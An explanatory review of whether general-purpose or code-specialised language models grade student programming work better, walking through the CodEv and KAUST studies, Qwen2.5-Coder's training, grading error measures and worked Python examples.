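# General-purpose and code-specialised language models as graders of programming work

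## What a grader of programs has to read and know

Automated grading of programming work means using software to mark the programs that students write. Older systems mostly ran each program on a set of test inputs and counted the correct outputs. This is fast and repeatable, but it doesn't measure how readable the code is, and it can give a nearly correct program the same score as a hopeless one. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can read the program itself. A teacher gives the model the assignment, the marking scheme and a student's code, and the model returns a mark with a written explanation. Researchers use the same method to check code that other models write. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found 42 studies of language models as judges of software work up to August 2025, 27 of them on generated code.

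A general-purpose model learns from many kinds of text, including code, while a code-specialised model gets extra training mainly on source code and programming tasks. Tseng, Wu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *CodEv* that general-purpose models grade programs better, although code-specialised models would seem the natural choice. They credited reading comprehension, which here means understanding the task description, the marking criteria and the grading instructions, as distinct from working out what a program does. Whether they are right depends partly on what grading requires.

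### What goes in and what comes out

He and colleagues define a language-model judge as a function:

$E(T, C, X, R) \to (Y, \mathcal{E}, F)$

T is the type of evaluation (scoring one item or comparing several), C is the criteria, X is the work to judge, and R is an optional reference. The judge returns a verdict Y and, optionally, an explanation $\mathcal{E}$ and feedback F on how to improve the work. In a programming course, C is usually a rubric, which lists the marking criteria and the marks for each, and R is a reference solution, a correct answer that the teacher supplies for comparison.

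Real set-ups fill these slots differently. Tseng and colleagues gave their models the problem statement, the criteria, the student's code and the code's results on test data. The criteria allotted 80 marks to correct output, 10 to readability and 10 to functionality. Each model had to give its reasons under each criterion, a comment for the student and a total out of 100.

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had models grade two exams at KAUST, a Saudi university. The prompt contained the question, the rubric, a reference solution, grading guidelines, a breakdown of every item that could earn marks, and the student's notebook (a file of code and text in separate cells). The models returned a score, any bonus marks and a rationale, and nobody ran the students' code.

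Those KAUST prompts were about 22,000 characters long on one exam and 16,000 on the other, and half to two thirds of that was reference material common to all students. The model therefore reads more about the exam than about the answer, so it is plausible that comprehension matters a good deal. But longer text isn't necessarily harder to understand, and one wrong line in a notebook can take more working out than several pages of guidelines.

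### Two wrong programs

One of the tasks that Tseng and colleagues used is small enough to work through by hand. The student's program reads a positive integer and prints the sum of its factors, leaving out the integer itself. For 12 the right answer is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 6 = 16. Suppose student A writes this in Python:

```python
n = int(input())
total = 0
for i in range(1, n + 1):
    if n % i == 0:
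        total = total + i
print(total)
```

Student B writes the same program with one line changed:

```python
for i in range(1, n // 2):
```

Python's `range` stops one short of its second number. A's loop therefore runs from 1 to 12, counts 12 as a factor of itself, and prints 28. B's loop runs from 1 to 5, misses the 6, and prints 10.

A's program correctly adds up all the factors of the integer, but the task was to add them up "leaving out the integer itself". A grader who looked only at the code would find no mistake, because catching this one requires understanding the task.

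B understood the task. Stopping at half of n is sensible, because no factor lies between n/2 and n, but the loop needed to end at `n // 2 + 1`. Rereading the assignment won't reveal this mistake. The grader has to trace the loop with an actual number or know Python well enough to spot the missing 1. Both involve working out what the code does, which is where one would expect extra training on code to help.

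Test results help a grader more than a reference solution does. If the reference solution loops over `range(1, n)`, A's and B's programs both differ from it, but so does a correct program that stops at `n // 2 + 1`, so the comparison helps only a grader who can tell a harmless difference from a harmful one. A grader who sees from a test that a program printed 10 for the input 12 knows that something is wrong. Any test would expose A's bug, because A's program is wrong by exactly n on every input, but a careless set of tests could miss B's, because B's program gives the right answer for every odd number except 3.

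Applying the criteria means giving no more than 10 marks for readability, deducting nothing for something the rubric doesn't mention, and not deducting for the same error under both correctness and functionality. A grader who does all this must still decide how many of the 80 marks for correct output A deserves. On outputs alone, A gets nothing and B gets perhaps half. But a teacher might well think A made the smaller mistake, one overlooked phrase, and give it 60. The rubric doesn't settle which mark is right. Setting marks at the human level means giving the marks human graders would give where the written criteria leave room for judgement. A model can understand the task, the rubric and the code and still be 40 marks too harsh.

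A grader therefore needs four abilities: understanding the task, applying the criteria, working out what the code does, and setting marks at the level a human would. If a general-purpose model's marks are closer to a teacher's than a code-specialised model's are, an overall score can't show whether the general-purpose model understands more or is just more lenient in a way that happens to suit that teacher.

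### How a code-specialised model is made

Qwen2.5-Coder, a 2024 model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most convenient case because its general-purpose parent, Qwen2.5, is available at the same sizes. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes six models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each keeps the architecture of the matching Qwen2.5 model and continues its training on new data.

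Most of those data are public code from GitHub in 92 programming languages. The team added web pages that mix code with explanation, synthetic code that they kept only if it ran, mathematics, and ordinary prose from the parent model's training set. They tried three mixtures on the 7-billion-parameter model and settled on 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. Compared with pure code, this mixture raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 42.8 to 62.9, and the average over all their tests from 31.3 to 55.0. Pure code stayed slightly ahead on the two coding measures in that comparison (49.8 against 48.3, and 40.3 against 38.3).

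Training then had three stages. The model first learned from 5.2 trillion tokens (word fragments) of single files, by predicting the next token and filling in gaps in the middle of a file. It then trained on about 300 billion tokens of whole repositories, so that it could handle code spread over many files. Finally, it learned to respond to requests through instruction tuning, first on tens of millions of rough examples, then on millions of better ones, and then on preferences between alternative answers.

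The detail that bears most on grading comes from the instruction stage, where a model is trained to follow requests in plain English. Hui and colleagues found that too many examples without code hurt the model's ability to write programs, so they removed most of them. A rubric is also written in plain English, but the specialised model was trained to follow such instructions almost entirely on requests that involve code.

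Both teams published scores on general tests, and those for the instruction-tuned models follow. The parent model's scores come from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

| Test | Model | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing short Python functions) | Qwen2.5 | 84.8 | 83.5 | 88.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 88.4 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder general knowledge) | Qwen2.5 | 56.3 | 63.7 | 69.0 |
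| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 45.6 | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | Qwen2.5 | 71.2 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.6 | 66.5 | 79.9 |

Specialisation raised code-writing scores by 4 to 6 points and lowered general-knowledge scores by 7 to 11. It also lowered instruction-following scores by 13 to 15 points at the two smaller sizes, but not at 32 billion parameters. The loss of general knowledge was smaller in the models before instruction tuning, where MMLU fell from 74.2 to 68.0 at 7 billion parameters and from 83.3 to 79.1 at 32 billion.

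The scores in the IFEval rows may not be directly comparable. The test has 541 prompts with instructions a program can check, such as a restriction on letter case or on keywords, and the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) lists four ways of computing the score. The parent's figures use the strict prompt-level score, the least forgiving of the four. Hui and colleagues don't say which method they used for the specialised model. A more forgiving one would raise that model's scores, so the gap at the smaller sizes is probably real and might be larger than it looks. For the same reason, the tie at 32 billion parameters could hide a gap.

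It is less clear how much any of this bears on grading. IFEval checks the form of an answer, and a model could pass every item and still overlook "leaving out the integer itself". MMLU-Pro mostly tests knowledge. The Qwen team has an in-house comprehension test, but the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives results only for general-purpose models.

CRUXEval tests the ability needed to grade student B's program. For each of 800 Python functions, the model must work out the output from the input, or the input from the output. Qwen2.5-Coder scores about 66% in both directions at 7 billion parameters, and 75% in one direction and 83% in the other at 32 billion. The parent model's coding tests all involve writing programs, so the published figures don't show how much of this skill the extra training added.

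The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a newer approach. Qwen3-Coder-Next still starts from a general base model, but then trains heavily on acting as a coding agent, a system that edits files, runs programs and reacts to the results. The team built about 800,000 software tasks with solutions a computer can check, and widened the coverage to 370 programming languages. They also kept synthetic data to a minority of the main training mixture, on the grounds that too much of it can over-specialise a model. A grader that only reads code gets no error messages to react to, so it isn't clear how much of the newer training carries over to marking.

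### Where the choice still arises

Among the strongest models, the distinction between general-purpose and code-specialised has largely faded. Closed models, which companies offer as a service without releasing the parameters, are now general-purpose and very good at code. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (October 2026) compared 32 models from seven families, and only three were specialised for code: two sizes of Qwen3-Coder, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code. The newest OpenAI and Google models in that set, GPT-5.6 and Gemini, are general-purpose, and they power those companies' coding agents.

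The choice between general-purpose and code-specialised models remains mainly among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. Size determines which of these a school could use. Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion parameters, but there are much smaller options. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) looked for coding models that fit on a single data-centre graphics processor as of July 2026. They chose Qwen3-Coder-Next (80 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time), Devstral Small (24 billion, from the French company Mistral and its partner All Hands AI) and GLM-4.7-Flash (30 billion, also with about 3 billion active). They were interested in companies that must keep proprietary code in-house. A school has a similar reason to keep exam scripts on its own machines, and doing so also avoids paying a company for every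 script.

Qwen2.5-Coder is two years old and no longer among the strongest models, but researchers still use it. As late as November 2026, *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used two small versions of it, alongside much newer general models such as Qwen3.8, to study the effect of code training. It was useful there partly because it is not a reasoning model, one trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. If a 2026 general-purpose reasoning model grades better than Qwen2.5-Coder, the difference could come from age, size or reasoning rather than from the lack of code specialisation.

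### How to measure a grader

Most grading studies compare the model's marks with human ones. Suppose two teachers and a model mark four answers out of 10:

| Student | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teachers' average | Model | Model minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between the model's mark and the human mark, ignoring direction. Here it is (1 + 2 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.5 marks. Bias is the average of the same differences with their signs kept. Here it is (−1 − 2 + 1 − 2) / 4 = −1, so this model is one mark too harsh on average. Both measures are needed because a model that gives half the class 3 marks too many and the other half 3 too few has a bias of zero but an MAE of 3.

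The human floor is the average disagreement between two human graders of the same work, here (2 + 0 + 4 + 0) / 4 = 1.5. It is a rough yardstick for a model, since we can hardly expect a model to agree with teachers better than they agree with each other. On one of the KAUST exams the floor was 2.61 marks out of 35, but the figure for individual pairs of graders ranged from 0.85 to 3.55.

In the example the MAE equals the floor, and it is tempting to call the model as good as a teacher. It isn't quite. As Habibullah and colleagues point out, averaging two graders cancels part of their individual noise, so the average is an easier target than either person. They therefore add a fairer test. For each student, take the model's mean distance from the two teachers taken separately, and subtract the distance between the teachers:

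d = ½(|M − G₁| + |M − G₂|) − |G₁ − G₂|

M is the model's mark, and G₁ and G₂ are the teachers' marks. The values for the four students are −1, 2, −2 and 2, which average +0.25. A positive average means the model disagrees with the teachers more than the teachers disagree with each other.

All of this concerns pointwise judging, in which the model scores one program alone. In pairwise judging, it chooses the better of two. When the correctness of the programs is known, the usual measure for both is accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Random guessing scores 50% on pairs with one right answer. Pairwise judging also doesn't require the model to mark as harshly or leniently as humans do, so a model that gives every program 40 marks too few can still pick the better one every time.

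## The study that credited reading comprehension

Tseng and colleagues wanted to make small models grade nearly as well as large ones, because commercial models cost a school money for every script and large open-weight models need expensive hardware. They did not set out to compare general-purpose and code-specialised models. Their method, CodEv (short for "Code Evaluation"), combines a step-by-step prompt with a vote over repeated runs. The remark about reading comprehension comes near the end of the paper, which they posted in January 2025.

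### Ninety programs and two prompts

Students wrote the programs in C for an introductory course. For one problem, they had to check whether four given angles form a cyclic quadrilateral, a four-sided figure whose corners all lie on one circle. Another was the sum-of-factors task described earlier. For the last, they had to write a recursive function that finds the greatest common divisor of two integers by Euclid's method. The team picked 30 students at random for each problem, for 90 programs in total, and used teaching assistants' marks as the standard.

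The study doesn't report how many assistants marked each program or how closely they agreed, so we don't know how much two assistants' marks would typically differ. A model whose mark differs from the assistant's by 6 might be as good as a second assistant or much worse.

Each model graded the programs under two prompts. The plain prompt requested only a score and some feedback. The step-by-step prompt requested the breakdown described earlier, with a mark and a reason for each criterion, then the comment, and finally the total. The order matters because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Under the step-by-step prompt, the model has therefore written three marks and three reasons before it gives a total, whereas under the plain prompt it can give a total before examining anything in detail.

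The team put every program to the same model ten times and kept the most frequent total. If the ten totals are 85 four times, 70 three times and 60 three times, the vote gives 85, whereas the median is 70 and the average is 73. The error they report is therefore

$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\,\text{Mode}(S_{i,1},\dots,S_{i,10}) - H_i\,\right|$

where $S_{i,q}$ is the model's total for student i on run q, $H_i$ is the human mark, and m is the number of students.

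### The scores

The two small models were Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion. The two large ones were the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Their mean absolute errors, in marks out of 100, were as follows.

| Model | Plain prompt, average of ten | Plain prompt, median | Plain prompt, vote | Step-by-step prompt, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
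| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02 | 17.42 | 17.22 | 12.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20.39 | 20.62 | 20.61 | 12.32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.20 | 5.81 | 6.30 | 6.50 |
| GPT-4o | 6.69 | 6.44 | 6.30 | 6.48 |

The last two columns both use the vote, so the difference between them comes from the prompt. Going through the criteria one by one cut Llama 3.1 8B's error by about a quarter and Gemma 2's by 40%. It did not help the large models, whose errors rose by about 0.2, too small a change to be meaningful on 90 programs.

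Choosing the vote over the other two ways of combining runs made much less difference. The vote beat averaging by 1.8 marks for Llama 3.1 8B, and the two were within 0.4 marks of each other for the other models. Tseng and colleagues write that most models did best with the vote, but in their table this is true of only two of the four.

Voting removes random variation between runs, and much of the error wasn't random. The team had each model grade the same work 20 times and computed an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the programs rather than between the runs. All four models scored above 0.97. Those figures describe the average of 20 runs, though, and a single run is less steady. The standard conversion is

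$r = \frac{R}{k - (k-1)R}$

where R is the reported figure and k is the number of runs. For one run it gives about 0.63 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.72 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.96 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 was by far the most consistent grader, and yet its marks were 12 or 21 away from the assistants' marks, depending on the prompt. It kept giving the same wrong mark, and no amount of voting will fix that.

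Tseng and colleagues conclude that even small models can produce scores close to those of human evaluators. That seems generous, because an average error of 12 marks is more than all the marks available for readability and about twice the error of the large models.

The CodEv team suggests that the remaining gap of about six marks between the large models and the assistants may come from human bias, since earlier work found that people tend to give higher marks than language models do. Jukiewicz (2025), in *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment*, later found the same pattern on a much larger scale, with teachers on an introductory course giving higher marks than any of 18 models on 6,081 answers. Human markers could well have been more generous in CodEv too, but readers can't check this because the team reports only the size of the errors, not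 their direction.

### The claim

Tseng and colleagues mention code-specialised models three times, all after the results. In the limitations, they write that experiments show code-specific models "may underperform" general-purpose ones of similar size when evaluating code quality. Under future work, they say that small general models often lack deep knowledge of code while specialised ones struggle with reading comprehension, and they call for small models that are good at both. In the conclusion, they drop the "may" and write that general-purpose models "with better reading comprehension outperform specialized LLMs in coding tasks", which they take as a sign that understanding text matters more than knowing about programming.

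The conclusion is bolder in two other ways. First, it refers to "coding tasks", which usually means writing programs, and Qwen2.5-Coder beat its general-purpose parent at writing programs at all three sizes compared earlier. Presumably the team meant grading. Second, it adds a cause, that specialised models grade worse because they read worse. Having the models grade can test whether they grade worse, but the claim about reading needs its own evidence.

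### The missing comparison

All four models in the results tables are general-purpose. The experiment description and the caption of the chart comparing small and large models name only those four. No code-specialised model is named in the text or the reference list, so a reader can't tell which specialised models the "experiments" involved, how big they were or how far behind they finished.

My best reading of the evidence would be too strong a phrase for what follows, but the team probably did try one or two.

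They do write "experiments show", and one sentence in the results seems to be left over from an earlier draft. Just after reporting that the large models come within about six marks of the assistants, they say that "these models" are prone to "additive errors or misinterpretations" and therefore unsuitable for automated grading. That is an odd thing to write about their best graders. My guess is that the sentence originally described models they later cut from the paper.

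If they did run such a test, it may not have been fair. Neither Llama 3.1 nor Gemma 2 had a code-specialised version at the time. Meta had built Code Llama on Llama 2, and Google had built CodeGemma on the first Gemma. Comparing the newer general-purpose models with either of these would have mixed the effect of specialisation with a generation of general progress.

The team didn't measure reading comprehension either, and their set-up is poorly suited to detecting its effects. Each task fits into a sentence or two, and the same three criteria apply to every problem, so there isn't much to misread. The models also saw test results, and most of the marks were for correct output, so a model that is weak at understanding code could still do well. The closest evidence on comprehension is that the general-purpose models sometimes faulted students for omitting checks that the problem didn't require.

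### What later papers took from CodEv

Later researchers have mostly borrowed CodEv's method. In *Rubric Is All You Need*, Pathak, Nakka and colleagues (2025) modelled one of their graders on CodEv's vote, using a rounded average when there was no clear majority. They also call CodEv's criteria "question-agnostic", meaning the same rubric is used for any problem, and argue for writing a rubric for each question. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues (2026) cite CodEv for its step-by-step prompting, repeated runs and agreement tests. Neither group repeats the claim about reading comprehension when discussing CodEv. Habibullah and colleagues, who did have both kinds of model grade the same exams, don't mention CodEv in their review of related work.

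Sahu and Borikar (2025), in *Autograder+*, come closer to the missing comparison, although they tested written feedback rather than marks. They had five models comment on 600 student programs and measured how closely each comment matched a teaching assistant's, using BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts word by word. The one code-specialised model, DeepSeek-Coder (33 billion parameters), scored 0.721. Two much smaller general-purpose models scored slightly higher, Falcon 3 (10 billion) at 0.744 and Llama 3.2 (3 billion) at 0.724.

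The other two models, Qwen3 8B and Phi-4-reasoning, weaken this apparent support for the claim, since they are also not code-specialised and scored 0.337 and 0.321. Both took about a minute per answer, against 12 to 21 seconds for the others, so their feedback may have included long chains of thought. The spread in scores among the models without code specialisation is nearly twenty times the gap between DeepSeek-Coder and the best of them. The five models also differ in maker, age and size. In addition, a comment can resemble an assistant's wording and still be wrong about the code.

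### Size, and why it doesn't settle the matter

CodEv's scores do support the conclusion that the large general-purpose models graded much better than the small ones. The cleanest comparison is between the two sizes of Llama 3.1. The larger model's error was 11 marks lower under the plain prompt and 6 marks lower under the step-by-step prompt. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but gaps of that size are unlikely to be due to chance.

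Other studies mostly had similar results. Pathak and colleagues found that their voting grader improved with larger models, and Jukiewicz found that "mini" and "nano" versions did worse than their full-size counterparts. GPT-4.1 nano failed 69% of the answers, while the full GPT-4.1 failed 41%. But the grades from Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's small models, agreed best with the teachers' grades, ahead of those from the much larger Claude Opus 4.1. Haiku was also the most lenient of the 18 models, and the teachers were more lenient still. Its leniency may partly explain why it ranked first, which is the problem with overall scores raised earlier.

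Tseng and colleagues attribute the advantage of large models to a better understanding of the problems and the criteria. That may be part of the reason, but larger models also tend to be better at tracing code and adding up marks. The improvement from the step-by-step prompt is just as ambiguous. The prompt has a small model reread the criteria, which could help it apply them, but it also gives the model more room to work through the program.

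### The experiment the claim would need

A fair test would compare pairs of models that differ, as far as possible, only in the extra code training. Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Coder at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters are the obvious choice. Both models in a pair would grade the same programs with the same prompt, and at least two people would mark every program to provide a human baseline.

Ninety programs would probably be too few. If the difference between two models' errors on the same program has a standard deviation of 12 marks, the average difference over 90 programs would have to exceed about 1.96 × 12 / √90 ≈ 2.5 marks to be distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 programs, the threshold falls to about 0.7 marks.

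The researchers would also have to separate harsh marking from poor understanding. If a specialised model gives every program 8 marks too few, its error is 8 marks, but adding 8 to each mark would make its grading perfect. Reporting the bias and recomputing the error without it would show how much of any gap comes from harshness. The correction should be estimated on a separate set of programs, or the model's corrected error will look too low.

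This would show whether general-purpose models grade better, but not why. Finding out why would require programs with two known kinds of mistake: misreadings of the task, like student A's, and slips in the code, like student B's. The graders would have to work without test results, which expose both kinds. If Tseng and colleagues are right, the general-purpose model should do better mainly on misreadings, and its lead there should outweigh any loss on slips. If it leads equally on both, reading comprehension is probably not the explanation.

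## Both kinds of model grading the same student exams

The KAUST study comes closest to the missing comparison. Habibullah and colleagues had seven code-specialised and ten general-purpose open-weight models grade the same two exams, and two people marked every student's work. The team mainly studied how reliable such graders are and how easily a change of prompt affects their grading. It didn't compare the two kinds of model, so an average for either kind has to be calculated from the paper's tables.

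### Two exams with two human marks each

The computer-vision exam had 570 students and three questions worth a total of 35 marks. Students adapted a ready-made image classifier to a new task, built an image-classifying neural network from scratch, and trained a model to label every pixel of a picture. The results exclude the bonus marks that students could earn. Twenty graders worked in ten fixed pairs, and both members of a pair independently marked the same group of about 57 students.

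The machine-learning exam came from a different, introductory course with 1,038 students. Its three questions covered regression, the neural-network library PyTorch, and classification. They were worth 56 marks plus up to 9 bonus marks. The 49 graders recorded regular and bonus marks together, so the scale is about 65.

The human floor was 2.61 marks on the computer-vision exam and 5.13 on the machine-learning exam, or 7.5% and 7.9% of the respective scales, so the graders were about equally consistent on both. Some disagreements were much larger. One computer-vision student received totals 24.1 marks apart, and the largest gap on the machine-learning exam was 41 marks, excluding nine students for whom one grader's mark was apparently never entered.

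Every model got the same neutral prompt, which cast it as "a strict but fair teaching assistant", and graded one question at a time. The temperature was 0, which makes a model pick its most likely next token and so give nearly the same answer on every run. The team first removed all saved outputs from the notebooks, including training logs, accuracy figures and pictures, so the models had to judge from the code alone whether a student's network would work. Grading the KAUST exams probably took more reading comprehension and code understanding than grading in CodEv, where the models had short instructions and test results.

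### Seventeen models under one prompt

The table gives each model's error and bias in marks under the neutral prompt, with negative figures for harsh marking.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Vision exam: MAE | Vision exam: bias | Machine-learning exam: MAE | Machine-learning exam: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Code-specialised** | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7 | 5.68 | −4.84 | 6.88 | +3.77 |
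| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 14 | 3.51 | −1.16 | 8.61 | +7.40 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 16 | 5.98 | −3.44 | 16.41 | +14.89 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 30 | 4.50 | −2.70 | 11.12 | +10.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 32 | 7.49 | −7.35 | 4.57 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 80 | 5.17 | −4.74 | 4.47 | +1.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 480 | 3.14 | +0.51 | 10.10 | +9.52 |
| **General-purpose** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 7.31 | −5.15 | 13.16 | +10.27 |
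| GLM-4-9B | 9 | 4.31 | +1.68 | 13.15 | +12.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 5.20 | −2.75 | 10.36 | +9.13 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 24 | 3.66 | −2.41 | 8.96 | +8.16 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 | 4.32 | −1.52 | 8.33 | +6.83 |
| GLM-4-32B | 32 | 2.85 | +0.50 | 8.03 | +7.29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 4.52 | −3.60 | 4.70 | +1.90 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 | 3.14 | +0.19 | 10.64 | +10.31 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 106 | 5.66 | −5.37 | 5.60 | −1.34 |
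| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 4.09 | −3.56 | 5.40 | +3.73 |
| **Human floor** | | 2.61 | | 5.13 | |

On a subset of 114 computer-vision students, the human marks had a standard deviation of 8. If marks followed a bell curve, a grader who gave every student the class average would be off by about 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 marks on average. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Llama-3.1-8B both had larger errors than that on the computer-vision exam. No model reached the human floor on that exam, but three did on the machine-learning exam: Qwen3-Coder-Next, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the general-purpose Llama-3.3-70B.

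Averaging the errors in the paper's tables gives 4.51 marks for the general-purpose models on the computer-vision exam, about half a mark better than the 5.07 for the code-specialised models. On the machine-learning exam there was practically no difference, with averages of 8.83 and 8.88 respectively.

Half a mark out of 35 is small, and it could easily be an accident of which models the team picked. There were plenty of students, and they pin down each model's error to within about 0.2 to 0.7 marks. But there were only seven models of one kind and ten of the other, and their errors vary a lot. The standard deviation on the computer-vision exam is 1.50 marks among the code-specialised models and 1.30 among the general-purpose ones, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

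$\sqrt{\frac{1.50^2}{7} + \frac{1.30^2}{10}} \approx 0.70$

The gap of 0.56 is smaller than one standard error. On the machine-learning exam the gap is 0.05 and the standard error about 1.85.

The averages also depend heavily on single models. Without Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the code-specialised average on the computer-vision exam falls to 4.66, and most of the general-purpose lead disappears. Without DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, the code-specialised average on the machine-learning exam falls to 7.63, and the code-specialised models lead by 1.2 marks.

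One pattern favours the reading-comprehension claim. The prompts for the computer-vision exam were longer than those for the machine-learning exam and, unlike them, included guidelines written for students. General-purpose models did relatively better on the computer-vision exam, as one would expect if comprehension were their advantage. But the exams also differ in subject, scale, rubric and students, so I'd expect a pattern like this to appear fairly often by chance.

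### Models that changed places

Individual models performed very differently on the two exams, which the averages don't show. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Z.ai's general-purpose GLM-4-32B are the same size. On the computer-vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B had the worst error of all 17 models, 7.49 marks, and GLM-4-32B had the best, 2.85. On the machine-learning exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was off by only 4.57 marks and GLM-4-32B by 8.03. A school that chose GLM-4-32B because of its computer-vision results would have had 76% more error on the machine-learning exam than with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

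The ranking of the largest Qwen models also reversed between the two exams, but in the opposite direction. The code-specialised Qwen3-Coder-480B did better than the general-purpose Qwen3-235B on the computer-vision exam (3.14 against 4.09, where lower is better) and worse on the machine-learning exam (10.10 against 5.40). The two models' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in any of the four comparisons, so the differences are not due to chance in which students sat the exam.

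There are 70 ways to pair a code-specialised model with a general-purpose one. In the paper's tables, the general-purpose model did better in 44 of these pairs on the computer-vision exam and in 32 on the machine-learning exam. In 38 pairs, the model that did better on one exam did worse on the other. A researcher who tested one model of each kind on one exam could therefore have concluded that either kind was better.

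Habibullah and colleagues measured the instability by ranking the models by error on each exam and calculating the rank correlation between the two orders. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order on both exams, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. The result was −0.07. Leaving out Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which went from last to second, raises the figure only to about 0.1. With 17 models the estimate is rough, and the true correlation could still be as high as 0.4. Even so, doing well on one exam was a poor guide to doing well on the other.

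### Harsh on one exam, generous on the other

Differences in bias explain much of the reshuffling. Relative to the graders, all 17 models marked the machine-learning exam more generously than the computer-vision exam, by 4 to 18 marks. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B went from 7.35 marks too low on the computer-vision exam to 0.21 too low on the machine-learning exam, while GLM-4-32B went from 0.50 too high to 7.29 too high. These shifts of about 7 marks brought Qwen's marks closer to the graders' and took GLM's further away, so the two models could change places without either becoming better or worse at understanding programs.

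The shift may have occurred because the models avoided extreme marks, which would make them too harsh on a strong class and too generous to a weak one. The graders gave an average of about 26 out of 35 (74%) on the computer-vision exam and about 30 out of 65 (46%) on the machine-learning exam. Adding the models' average bias to those figures gives model averages of about 67% and 56%. The models' average was also lower on the machine-learning exam, but by much less.

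Llama-3.1-8B is an extreme case, as it gave most students similar marks. On the subset of 114 computer-vision students, its totals had a standard deviation of only 2.1 marks, against 8.0 for the graders. The team didn't test this explanation for the other models, and the different rubrics and scales may also have contributed.

Harshness could also account for the half-mark gap between the two kinds. On the computer-vision exam, the code-specialised models were on average 3.4 marks too harsh and the general-purpose ones 2.2. On the machine-learning exam, both kinds were about 6.8 marks too generous, and the gap in error disappeared. The paper doesn't report errors with the bias removed, which would properly test this explanation. But when the team trained five small models, including both kinds, on the graders' marks, the models' errors became almost equal, which suggests that much of the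 original difference was easy to correct.

A total can also look well calibrated when the marks for individual questions aren't, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. On the computer-vision exam, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B was only 1.16 marks too harsh overall, but it was 0.89 marks too generous on the first question and 1.30 and 0.75 marks too harsh on the other two.

### Comparing models of similar size or from one family

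Model size could explain some of the differences between the two groups. The code-specialised models range from 7 to 480 billion parameters and the general-purpose ones from 8 to 235 billion, although the middle of both groups is around 30 billion.

Neither kind of model was consistently better when models of roughly the same size were compared. Among the smallest models, the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had an error of 6.88 marks on the machine-learning exam, against just over 13 for both of the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. On the computer-vision exam, it ranked between them. Among models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, all three general-purpose models did better than both code-specialised ones on the computer-vision exam. On the machine-learning exam, the two code-specialised models had the lowest and highest errors of the five.

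Comparing only Qwen models at least removes differences between companies. All three Qwen2.5-Coder models had larger errors than the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B on the computer-vision exam but smaller errors on the machine-learning exam, even though Qwen2.5-72B is more than twice as large as any of them. In the next generation, Qwen3-Coder-30B did worse than the much larger Qwen3-235B on both exams, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better than Qwen3-235B on one exam and worse on the other.

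Within the Qwen2.5-Coder family, more parameters didn't reliably help either. The error on the computer-vision exam fell from 5.68 marks at 7 billion parameters to 3.51 at 14 billion, then rose to 7.49 at 32 billion. The team suspects that the largest version held students too closely to the reference solution, since it often took marks off for different variable names or a different order of layers. Removing that solution from the prompt cut its error to 3.12 marks. The model's failure to tell harmless differences from harmful ones could come from weak code understanding, from misreading the purpose of the reference solution, or from both.

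### The closed models

The best graders in the study were closed, general-purpose models. Their errors under the neutral prompt were as follows.

| Model | Vision exam | Machine-learning exam |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1.64 | 3.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.86 | 3.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.43 | 3.54 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 3.34 | 7.53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.54 | 4.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.10 | 3.47 |
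| GPT-5.4 | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Human floor | 2.61 | 5.13 |

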